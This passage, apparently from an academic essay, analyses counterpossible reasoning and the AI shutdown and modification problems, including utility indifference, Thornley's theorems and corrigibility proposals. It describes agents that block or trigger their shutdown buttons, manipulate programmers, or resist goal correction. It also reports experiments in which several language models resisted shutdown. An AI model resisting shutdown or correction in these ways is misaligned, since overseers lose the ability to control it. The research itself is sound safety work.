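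Many agents may never need a counterpossible. "My procedure outputs 'ask'" can mean that whichever procedure I have outputs "ask". That is possible, because the machine could have had a different program. It can also mean that the very function the machine actually has outputs "ask", which is impossible if that function outputs silence. Kocurek argues that the first reading is enough to give functional theory's usual verdicts, and that it suits agents who don't know what procedure they use. Schwarz likewise asks why an agent shouldn't just suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A.

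Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a version of their theory in which the agent imagines using a different function. They say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine that function behaving like the other one. But their objection assumes that the prediction would still have been about the original function. If the machine had come with a different program, the operators would have copied that program, and ordinary causal reasoning is enough to suppose this.

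The readings differ when the same function also runs somewhere with no causal connection to the agent's own program. Suppose the operators test an older machine that happens to run the same function. If the function itself output "ask", the older machine would ask too, but if only the present machine's program were different, the older one would behave as before and the schedule would stay the same.

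Schwarz gives an example in which the impossible reading leads to a strange recommendation. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father followed functional decision theory in the same situation. If the theory recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would rather be miserable than not exist, so functional decision theory recommends having the child. If he supposed only that his own procedure was different, his father's choice wouldn't have to change.

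Kocurek identifies a condition under which the two readings coincide, given some modest assumptions. Write D for the procedure the machine has at each world, whichever it is, and d for the function it actually has. The condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, is

P(D = d // D outputs "ask") = P(D = d // d outputs "ask") = 1

The machine must be certain that it would still have this very function, both when it supposes that the procedure it has outputs "ask" and when it supposes that this very function does. The first requirement is more demanding, because there are possible worlds where the machine has another program and asks, and the machine has to ignore them all in favour of an impossible world where this function outputs "ask". Kocurek notes that this violates the condition that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones.

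Most people don't meet this condition, because they don't know their own decision procedure. Kocurek allows that someone might come to meet it after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or by becoming convinced that they would follow a certain decision theory whatever it recommended. Artificial agents that can read their source code are better candidates. But a machine that knew exactly which program it runs would still fail the condition if it thought, "if my program had asked, my developers would have written a different one."

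### Avoiding the impossible

The researcher Jessica Taylor thinks a good theory of impossible suppositions is unlikely, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually reaches a contradiction. She starts with a robot that has seen that its source code is A, has done X, and felt that it could have done Y. The robot later runs A and finds that it outputs X. It seems that A would have had to output something it doesn't for the robot to have done Y. Taylor describes two ways to avoid this conclusion.

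According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While the robot is choosing, it doesn't know its own output, so it can use material conditionals to work out what follows if it does X and what follows if it does Y. It then picks the act with the better guaranteed result. Once it has worked out that its program A outputs X, every conditional that starts with "if the robot does Y" is trivially true, because the robot doesn't do Y.

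On this view, how a choice is assessed depends on what the assessor knows. An observer with enough computing power to run the shutdown machine's program in advance could not say whether silence was a good choice, because that observer would have no alternative to compare it with. The view also brings back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Conditional probabilities could replace the material conditionals, but defining them as ratios in the ordinary way wouldn't help against the Troll Bridge argument.

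Taylor came to prefer the view that an agent's source code depends on its *policy*, the function that maps each possible series of observations to an action. The robot did X after seeing code A. A robot that did Y in that situation would have a different policy, so it could not have had code A. If the robot had done Y, its code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have seen B. This counterfactual involves no impossible world, and the agent can't use a proof about A to show that Y would be disastrous.

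The drawback is that the past then depends on the robot's later act, including what the robot saw before it chose and what its programmers wrote before that. Taylor accepts that this makes the analysis harder and that her theory is unfinished.

Supposing a different output of one's own program may also lead to bad choices. Suppose that an agent has repeatedly chosen between a left path that pays 10 and a right path that pays 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Such a program might be most likely in a very different world, perhaps one where the right path usually pays 100. The agent could then go right because that path pays well in the imagined world, even though it pays only 5 in the actual one. Taylor replies that it would be even stranger to imagine that a program built to maximize its payoff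 goes right while the payoffs stay the same.

The shutdown machine faces a similar risk. Developers who would write a program that asks for more time might also work with more lenient operators. If so, supposing that it asks would lower the machine's credence in K even when the test only checks the factory, because the machine would treat its request as favourable evidence about its developers.

### Learning which counterpossibles to believe

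Researchers have established methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment, but no comparable methods for working out what depends on a function's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They are somewhat encouraged that mathematicians reason easily about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. Soares and Levinstein add that the theory needs an account of similarity between procedures, since most predictors run at best an approximation of the agent.

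Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could use standard machine-learning methods to find out which graphs, or which orderings of worlds, earn the most utility in typical situations. The shutdown machine would need more than records of past behaviour, because the averages are 24 for machines that ask and 80 for machines that stay silent, whether the operators run copies or check factories. The developers could find out which test the operators use by assigning programs to machines at random. The averages would stay at 24 and 80 if the operators run copies, but would change to 67.2 and 56 if the operators check factories.

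This experiment compares machines with different programs, so it is evidence about what would happen if "the procedure I have" gave another output. No experiment can make "this very function" return something it doesn't return. An agent can start reasoning about that supposition by using Kocurek's method of trying out other interpretations, but Kocurek concedes that which interpretations are reasonable depends on the context.

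## Conditional beliefs about being shut down

The machine in the running example uses conditional beliefs to predict what its operators will do. Some researchers have proposed writing a conditional belief into an agent's goals as well, so that the agent has no reason to care whether anyone switches it off. Whether this works depends on what kind of supposition the goal contains.

### The shutdown problem

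In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) imagine an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have written a utility function U<sub>N</sub>, which is a first attempt at describing what they want and may contain mistakes. They also have a function U<sub>S</sub> that rewards shutting down safely. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into a function U that meets five conditions.

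1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to shut down.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U<sub>N</sub>.

The obvious way to combine U<sub>N</sub> and U<sub>S</sub>, using U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does, can give the agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the agent expects 100 from carrying on. If shutting down is worth 60, the agent does better by keeping the programmers away from the button, and if it is worth 140, the agent does better by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 100 for shutting down removes both incentives, but only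 until the value the agent expects from carrying on changes.

Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward to the agent's prospects. If a is the agent's first act and E stands for expected value, then

U = U<sub>N</sub>, if nobody presses the button

U = U<sub>S</sub> + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

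The second term of f(a) cancels the utility the agent expects from shutting down, and the first replaces it with the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on. Since f(a) doesn't depend on anything the agent does after the button is pressed, it doesn't affect how the agent then behaves, and the agent shuts down as U<sub>S</sub> requires.

The bar in "U<sub>N</sub> | no press" marks an ordinary conditional expectation, so the agent's credit is what one should expect on learning that nobody pressed the button. It is natural but inaccurate to describe this credit as what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed it.

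### Credit for a failed task

Suppose a task is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each outcome has probability 0.5. The button has no effect on the task, and the programmers have no plans to press it. The agent can build a device that presses the button exactly when the task fails. Without the device, the agent expects 50. With the device, it gets 100 if the task succeeds and the credit for a press if the task fails. The size of that credit depends on how one supposes that the button was not pressed.

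- *By conditional probability*, the credit is 100. Once the device is in place, the button stays up only if the task has succeeded. The device is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100.
- *By an intervention judged in advance*, the credit is 50. Before the task is over, the agent supposes that something holds the button up whatever the device does. This tells it nothing about the task, so it expects 50. The device is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75.
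- *By a counterfactual judged in the light of the press*, the credit is 0. The press shows that the task has failed, and the task would still have failed if the button had stayed up. The device is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, the same as doing nothing.

A device that presses the button exactly when the task succeeds reverses the incentives.

| Basis of the credit | Value with a press on failure | Value with a press on success | Value with no device |
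|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Intervention judged in advance | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| Counterfactual judged after the press | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent that used conditional probabilities would give up as much as 50 to build the first device, and as much as 50 to dismantle the second. Judging the intervention in advance only halves these incentives.

To see why the last method removes them, let v be what the agent would get if the button stayed up. The average of v over all cases is

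E[v] = P(press) × E[v | press] + P(no press) × E[v | no press]

The counterfactual credit is E[v | press], so the agent's total is E[v], which is 50 whatever sets off the button. The conditional method replaces E[v | press] with E[v | no press], and the advance method replaces it with E[v]. Neither replacement changes the total if presses are unrelated to the agent's luck, but an agent that can build devices can make presses depend on its luck. The advance method's figure of 50 is a correct belief about the task but a bad credit, because the agent can choose when to collect it, like a customer who can return any item for the shop's average price and so returns only the cheap ones.

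Calculating the counterfactual credit takes three steps: updating on the evidence, intervening and predicting. The formula also needs a small change, because f has to depend on what the agent has observed as well as on its first act. f would still not depend on the agent's last act, so the agent would still shut down after a press.

### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues found the problem with conditional credit themselves. In their example, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent acts as if committing to press the button on tails could make the coin land heads.

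The example with the arm and the coin is harmless, but other versions are not. An agent that couldn't reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that the programmers would press the button. An agent that expected the programmers to shut it down after news it regarded as very good would have an incentive to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which Lewis criticized in 1981 for promoting "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggest counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem and leave the details to future work.

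The comparison is helpful but could mislead, because giving the agent a different decision theory wouldn't remove the incentive. Building the arm causes the agent to receive a larger credit after tails, so a causal decision theorist with this utility function would build it too. The incentive comes from the conditional probability in the agent's goal, not from its rule for choosing. The designers have to replace that probability, and the table shows that they also have to choose the right causal replacement.

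### Armstrong's variants

Armstrong has proposed several kinds of indifference, which his list *all the indifference designs* sorts partly by the counterfactual they use. In what he calls the evidential version, the agent calculates as if the probability of a button press were fixed whatever it does. It can then gain by making a press much less likely but much more rewarding, because it ignores the drop in probability. Armstrong too likens this to manipulating the news.

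His original proposal used a causal counterfactual. *The best value indifference method so far* describes it as relying on very unlikely quantum events that stop the button from working or set it off, regardless of what anyone wants. The agent cares only about cases where one of these events happens. It can't affect their probability, so it gains nothing by making a human more or less likely to press the button.

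This raises a problem, because the words "had it not been pressed" fit two suppositions. In one, a quantum event blocks the button, so the programmers have tried to shut the agent down and failed. In the other, they never press it and may be content. Suppose the agent would earn 100 with contented programmers, but only 20 with programmers who had just pressed a button that didn't work and were looking for the power cable. If the credit for a press is 20, the agent still has a reason to stop the programmers from wanting to press. If the credit is 100, that reason disappears, but the agent has to suppose that whatever made them press was absent. In a structural model, the credit of 20 comes from intervening on the button's signal, and the credit of 100 from intervening on the programmers' decision.

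Armstrong came to prefer a method he calls translation. It starts from a default probability of a press, say 0.2. If the agent's action raises the probability to 0.5, the method adjusts the weights of the agent's two reward functions so that the expected weight of the second returns to 0.2.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a more general account. They call an event riggable if an agent can change the event's probability by changing its own policy. In their example, a robot at a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands only to people old enough to drink. It later works at the bar, where it earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives everyone a wristband.

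One remedy is to base the reward on whether the customer *would have had* a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. Calculating this takes the same three steps as before: updating beliefs about the customer's age on everything the robot has seen, replacing the robot's policy with the default of always checking, and working out the result. With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. But the actual wristband no longer determines the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this is no use if humans are meant to control the agent through the actual event, and a shutdown button is meant to give them that kind of control.

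Their causal remedy relies on random checks. A human inspects the ID of one attendee in a hundred, and only drinks served to those attendees count towards the reward. The robot can't tell beforehand whom the human will inspect, so it does best by treating everybody correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe how to make an agent act as if an event will never happen. If its reward is a constant whenever a coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, just as it would if it thought heads impossible. Soares and colleagues prove that their indifferent agent treats its button the same way. Until it sees whether anyone presses the button, it acts exactly like an agent that maximizes U<sub>N</sub> and believes nobody will press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke define such disbelief only for events the agent can't rig. The agent can rig a press, which is why disbelief in it leads the agent to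 build the arm.

The credit also depends on the point at which the agent estimates its future reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines systems that learn what people want from people's behaviour. It considers a credit equal to the reward the system would expect once it had reached the state where it can be shut down. With this credit, a system can still gain by taking a route that never reaches that state. The paper suggests instead a credit equal to the expected reward "if shutdown is avoided", which again could mean either learning that shutdown is avoided or causing it to be avoided.

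### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which agents will interfere with their shutdown buttons, without assuming that they maximize a utility function. In his setting, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These acts change only the probability of a press, not what the agent should expect given a press or given no press. His First Theorem has six conditions.

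1. *Option Set Independence.* The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
2. *Backward Induction.* It predicts what it would choose next after each act, and uses these predictions to evaluate the acts.
3. *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.* It is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it tried to interfere with the button.
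4. *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.* If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift of probability from one to the other.
5. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. *Better Chances.* It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

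It follows that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers carrying on to shutting down, and to cause one if it has the opposite preference. By Backward Induction, the agent treats each act as a lottery between carrying on and shutting down. The two indifference conditions ensure that having interfered makes neither result worse. By Better Chances, the agent then prefers whichever act makes its preferred result more likely.

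An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that this is hard for a useful agent with complete preferences, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long life, and prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three to that short life. It can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it is indifferent about at most six pairs and must have a preference about the other 30 or more.

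His Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will sacrifice to interfere. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow will also, on plausible assumptions, give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent shutdown, and impatient agents aren't very useful.

Indifference methods avoid these results by violating Option Set Independence, because the correction to the agent's utility varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley thinks this approach shows some promise, but he cites the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

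### What a request to shut down is evidence for

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the First Theorem leaves out the most important conditional belief. He focuses on the narrower problem of designing agents that shut down on request when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. People sometimes cite the difficulty of shutting agents down as a reason to expect such catastrophes.

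1. The First Theorem describes what an agent does given its preferences between carrying on and shutting down when nobody has asked it to stop.
2. In the cases that matter, a human has asked it to stop, and it updates on the request before it acts.
3. The request is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so the agent becomes more confident that not complying would end badly.
4. Catastrophe is so costly that many agents will then prefer to shut down.
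5. Separately, an agent that cares about what people want won't be indifferent between obeying a request and defying it, so it violates Thornley's third condition.
6. The theorem therefore doesn't show that it is hard to design agents that shut down in these cases.

Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when he tells it to.

Suppose an agent values carrying on safely at 100, shutting down at 0 and a disaster at −1,000, and has credence 0.01 that carrying on will lead to disaster. Carrying on is then worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. Suppose people would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the cases where disaster is coming and in 5 per cent of the others. A request raises its credence in disaster to 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 0.15. Carrying on is then worth about −69, so the agent wants to shut down, as premises 3 and 4 require.

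It also has no reason to block requests. It expects about 93 (0.9405 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000) if it lets them through and obeys them, and 89 if it blocks them all. Blocking a request doesn't make disaster less likely, and an agent that remembers blocking requests can't treat their absence as good news.

Thornley's setting excludes this case. If the agent lets requests through and nobody makes one, its credence in disaster falls to about 0.001, but if nobody makes one because the agent has blocked them, its credence stays at 0.01. The agent's act therefore changes what it should expect given that it carries on, which Thornley's definition rules out. If the request comes first and the button adds no further information, the theorem applies again with the agent's new beliefs and predicts that the agent will try to cause a press. Thornley would count this as a failure. Thorstad drops the requirement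 not to cause a press because he doesn't think it undesirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

But the argument from belief depends on what the agent wants. A second agent might have the same credences but value a disaster at 100, the same as carrying on safely. A request still raises its credence in disaster to 0.15, but the expected value of carrying on stays at 100. The agent expects about 94 if it lets requests through and obeys them, and 100 if it blocks them, so it will give up some value to block them. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend the pessimistic conclusion by assuming that agents will be largely unconcerned about human preferences, but says this assumption would need its own defence.

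The argument also depends on how the agent explains the request. If it thought people were equally likely to make the request whether or not disaster was coming, the request would not change how likely it thought disaster was. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a similar earlier result, in which a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

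Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that fully understands requests but resists them. Its goal is to maximize everyone's internal satisfaction, and it is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants would do this better. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are unhappy with what it is doing. But a request can change an agent's mind only about questions its goal leaves open, and their complaint isn't evidence that the drugs don't work, so the agent keeps drugging people and resists being turned off.

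Thornley considers something close to premise 5 and doubts that designers could rely on it. They could train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but it might learn to avoid only the methods they had tested, and go on to build a decoy button or a copy of itself without one. The agent might also interfere despite its dislike if the opportunity were unusually good. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop.

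I think Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't establish his narrower claim. They still matter for the original problem, since a shutdown button is supposed to work even when the agent is confident that the people pressing it are wrong.

Experiments with language models are consistent with both sides. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models partway through a series of mathematics problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Instructing the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told how to shut themselves down, or when told that a more capable system would replace them. Being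 told about a replacement gives a model no reason to think that carrying on would be harmful, so premise 3 does not easily explain why it worked. The models may just have understood the task better.

### What a better conditional leaves unsolved

Replacing the conditional credit with a counterfactual one stops the agent from managing the news, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop safely on a shutdown command takes 1 off a utility of 100, and that without this feature a press would lead to an accident worth −1,000 under U<sub>S</sub>. The agent leaves the feature out, because the correction fully compensates it for anything it loses under U<sub>S</sub>. With either credit, its total is 100 without the feature and 99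 with it, however likely a press is and however bad the accident.

This difficulty comes from the agent's preferences. The agent knows exactly what would happen if someone pressed the button, but it has no reason to care because it has been made indifferent. Soares and colleagues think this will be harder to fix than the problem with the coin, and see a tension between their fourth and fifth conditions. An agent that otherwise just maximizes U<sub>N</sub> won't use any resources to preserve its shutdown behaviour, and it isn't clear how many it should use.

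Thornley has explored agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between a short life and a long one. Thorstad describes later work on this idea, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to choose the length of their life at random and to do as well as they can given that length. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent has two moves in which to collect coins, and can gain three more moves by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent steps on the button and collects two coins. The trained agent steps on the button only some of the time, and would not do so more often if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins.

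Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores the effect of paying on whether you go to jail. The trained agent likewise takes the length of its life as given, although its actions can change it. The designers intend the agent to ignore that influence, but Thorstad objects that this makes it less useful whenever carrying on would do some good.

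Other proposals rank the agent's goals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its own reward and some catastrophic states earn positive reward. He proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every problem of this class. He instead uses five reward functions in strict order of priority, with deference to humans first and the task last. Benavoli and colleagues give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, but only when a human has issued it. An agent with such priorities never has to calculate what it would have gained if nobody had pressed the button, so its designers don't need to choose a conditional for that calculation. The agent does need the right preferences in each context, and Benavoli and colleagues say these are hard to learn from human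 preference data.

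## Conditional beliefs about being modified

Modification leaves a machine running, perhaps with different beliefs or goals, whereas shutdown ends its beliefs. A machine considering modification has to use its present beliefs to reason about a change in those beliefs.

Suppose that the operators sometimes alter a machine overnight, after writing its schedule. The alteration leaves the machine 95 per cent sure that the schedule is empty, whatever is on it, and the machine doesn't notice the alteration unless the operators tell it. The operators mostly alter machines with a scheduled shutdown, and they rarely tell the machines they have done so.

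| Schedule | Overnight | Evening credence | Machine's credence in K next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | altered, not told | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| K | altered and told | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| K | not altered | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| ¬K | altered, not told | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| ¬K | altered and told | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| ¬K | not altered | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Let M be the claim that the operators alter the machine. "How likely is K if M?" can then mean several things.

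- *The machine's present credence in K on the supposition of M.* By conditional probability this is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80, because M is evidence of a scheduled shutdown. If the machine supposes that something brought the alteration about regardless of the schedule, it is 0.44, since changing a machine's beliefs puts nothing on the schedule.
- *The credence it would have after the alteration.* This is 0.05, unless the operators tell it.
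- *The credence it would have on learning of the alteration.* A notice is equally likely to come with a scheduled shutdown or without one, so conditionalization gives 0.50. The altered machine will reach this figure only if it can still conditionalize.

An observer who knows only that the operators altered the machine should use 0.80 to judge whether it is in danger, but 0.05 to predict what it will do in the morning, because the machine will act on that second figure.

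### Supposing an alteration and learning of one

An agent that learns A usually also learns that it has learned A. This rarely matters, but Richmond Thomason found conditionals for which it does. *New Surprises for the Ramsey Test* (Willer 2010) uses the example "If Sally is deceiving me, I do not believe it", said by someone who thinks Sally is very clever. The speaker can reasonably accept this conditional. But if he learned that Sally was deceiving him, he would believe it, and the second half of the conditional would be false.

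The machine can likewise think, "If I have been altered, I do not know it." Its credence that it doesn't know, conditional on having been altered (M), is 0.23 / 0.25 = 0.92. If the operators notify it of the change, its credence that it doesn't know falls to 0, because its evidence is then M together with the notice. Indicative supposition therefore can't always mean asking what one would believe on learning A.

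Levi thought that supposing A temporarily puts an agent in the belief state it would be in if it accepted A, and that this is why supposing is useful in deliberation. Willer argues that this can't be right.

1. A modest agent accepts "if I have been altered, I do not believe it". By the Ramsey test, the state it reaches by supposing the alteration includes "I do not believe that I have been altered".
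2. That state also includes "I have been altered", because that is what the agent supposed.
3. If it were a belief state of a rational agent, who knows what it believes, it would include "I believe that I have been altered" as well.
4. It would then be contradictory, although there is nothing contradictory about the supposition.

Willer also uses these conditionals against modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and "if A, then B". He says rational agents should accept "it is not the case that I have been altered and do not believe it", because its negation has the form of Moore's paradox. Modus ponens then lets them combine this with "if I have been altered, I do not believe it" to infer "I have not been altered". A machine that reasoned this way would treat its operators' secrecy as proof that they had not altered it.

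The conclusion is clearly wrong, but modus ponens may not be the source of the error. The machine can't sensibly be certain that it is altered and unaware of it, but it can think this fairly likely. In the evening, its credence that it will be altered and unaware of it in the morning is 0.23, so it has no reason to rule this out.

Chalmers and Hájek's *Ramsey + Moore = God* draws an even stranger consequence from a common reading of the Ramsey test. On this reading, "if p, then q" is acceptable to someone exactly when they would accept q if they accepted p and considered q.

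1. A rational person who accepts p and considers "I believe p" will accept that too. Otherwise they would be in the position of saying "p, and I do not believe p".
2. By the test, they should therefore accept "if p, then I believe p" for every p, which amounts to thinking that they are omniscient.
3. A rational person who accepts "I believe p" and considers p will accept p, for a similar reason.
4. They should therefore accept "if I believe p, then p" for every p, and think that they are infallible.

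On this test, the machine should accept "if I have been altered, I believe that I have", and conclude that no alteration could escape its notice. Chalmers and Hájek take their repair from Ramsey's next sentence, which describes people as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p. On this reading, a conditional is acceptable when P(q|p) is high. For the machine's conditional, P(q|p) is only 0.08. On the same reading, someone can accept "if my business partner is cheating on me, I will never know it", as long as the partner is discreet enough.

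John Williams (2012), in *Moore-paradoxical belief, conscious belief and the epistemic Ramsey test*, agrees that the epistemic Ramsey test is faulty but rejects their argument against it. He thinks applying the test would require us to regard everyone as omniscient.

### Trusting one's future credences

In a paper called "Belief and the Will", van Fraassen proposed a principle about how present credences should relate to future ones. If P<sub>new</sub> stands for the agent's credences at some later time, the principle, called reflection, is

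P(H | P<sub>new</sub>(H) = r) = r

For example, your current confidence in rain, conditional on your being 70 per cent confident of it tomorrow, should be 70 per cent. An agent that is sure it will change its mind only by conditionalizing on true evidence has good reason to follow this rule. Egan's argument from anticipation relied on a similar idea.

Alteration breaks the connection. If the machine has credence 0.05 in K tomorrow morning, the operators have altered it without telling it. Its present credence in K, conditional on having that credence tomorrow, is 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83. Reflection requires this conditional credence to be 0.05, so the machine would have to treat being made complacent as evidence against K.

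Philosophers often illustrate the point with drugs. In David Christensen's example, a drug makes people sure that they can fly. Someone who expects to take it shouldn't conclude that they will probably be able to fly. Forgetting is a similar case. You may be certain that you ate spaghetti tonight and expect to be unsure of it in a year, but that doesn't give you a reason to be less sure now. Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of his critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens.

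One argument for reflection is that agents who violate it can be led into a sure loss. A bookmaker sells the machine two tickets in the evening.

- One costs 0.82 and pays 1 if K is true. The bookmaker refunds the price unless the machine wakes with credence 0.05 in K.
- The other costs 0.11 and pays 0.50 if the machine wakes with that credence.

The tickets are worth about 0.83 and 0.115 by the machine's evening credences, so it buys both. If the operators alter it without telling it, it will sell the first ticket back in the morning for 0.06, and its total loss is 0.82 − 0.06 + 0.11 − 0.50 = 0.37. Otherwise it loses 0.11.

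It would be odd to blame the evening credences for this. The machine sells the ticket too cheaply because the operators changed its credences without giving it any evidence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that the betting argument for reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without them, an agent that conditionalizes and obeys the rules of probability can violate reflection without facing a sure loss, while an agent that updates by any other rule still faces one. If so, one can use bets made at different times to defend conditionalization without accepting reflection. In his 1995 paper, van Fraassen generalized his account and stopped relying on bets.

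### Beliefs at a counterfactual state

The table of alterations gives the machine's evening credence in each row and, separately, the credence in K that it will have if that row is true. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) builds the same separation into game theory. Game theorists usually assume that if one player switched strategies, the others would carry on as before. Halpern and Pass consider players who think others might notice the switch and respond. For instance, two firms may each refrain from suing the other because a plan to sue could leak and provoke a much more costly lawsuit in return.

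In Halpern and Pass's model, every state specifies what each player does and believes. To work out what switching strategies would lead to, a player applies Lewis's imaging to the credences the player actually has, not to those the player would have after switching. A cautious player therefore evaluates a reckless strategy in a cautious frame of mind, even though the player's frame of mind is reckless in the states where the player adopts that strategy. Halpern and Pass also require each player to believe that the other players would still be rational if the player switched, but not that the player would be.

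In another of their examples, someone secretly gives a player a drug that affects how he evaluates his situation, so he gives probability 0 to the state he is really in. In the nearest state where he plays differently, he has also taken the drug, and his beliefs there are quite unlike his beliefs in any state he thinks switching could lead to. He can therefore be certain about what he would believe after switching, and be wrong.

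The machine calculates its causal figure the same way. To suppose M, it moves credence from the unaltered rows to the altered rows with the same schedule, so its credence in K stays at 0.44. The calculation doesn't use the 0.05, which describes the machine in the altered rows.

### Present goals and future goals

A modification can change what an agent wants instead of what it believes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that chooses, with each action, the goal or policy it will have next, but cannot modify its beliefs about the world. In one example, an agent is supposed to play chess through a text interface, with rewards between 0 and 1 for legal moves and wins. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command replacing its goal with one that is fully satisfied whatever happens.

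Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per turn if it keeps its goal. With the new goal it would stop trying to win, and its average reward would fall to 0.1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it predicts its later moves and which goal it uses to judge them.

| Predicts later moves from | Judges results by | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
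| the goal it will then have | the goal it will then have | 0.6 | 1 |
| its present goal | its present goal | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| the goal it will then have | its present goal | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The agent in the top row submits the command. An agent that predicts its later actions as if nothing had changed is indifferent, so it might change its goal by accident or for a trivial advantage. Only the agent in the bottom row has a reason not to submit the command. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current goal. The machine should treat changes to its beliefs the same way, predicting its morning behaviour from 0.05 but judging whether that behaviour is wise by 0.80.

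But an agent that judges every change by its current goal will also oppose changes its designers want. If the designers found they had rewarded the wrong thing and tried to correct the chess agent's goal, the agent would expect the correction to lower its score.

### A reward for accepting updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn almost any goal G into one that gives the agent no reason to resist proper updates, including shutdown. The designers let the agent refuse updates at no cost, then reward it for not doing so. Each act a comes in two versions, a<sub>0</sub>, which refuses any update that arrives, and a<sub>1</sub>, which accepts it. If Q(a<sub>0</sub>) is the value under G that the agent predicts for doing a and refusing, the new rewards are

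reward for a<sub>0</sub> = Q(a<sub>0</sub>)

reward for a<sub>1</sub> = Q(a<sub>0</sub>) + δ

where δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

Hudson illustrates the idea with an off-switch. Suppose that a task is worth 100, unplugging the switch first costs 10, and a human is going to ask the agent to stop. With a bonus of 1, the values are:

| Act | Stop request | Value under G | New reward |
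|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Do the task | accept | 0 | 101 |
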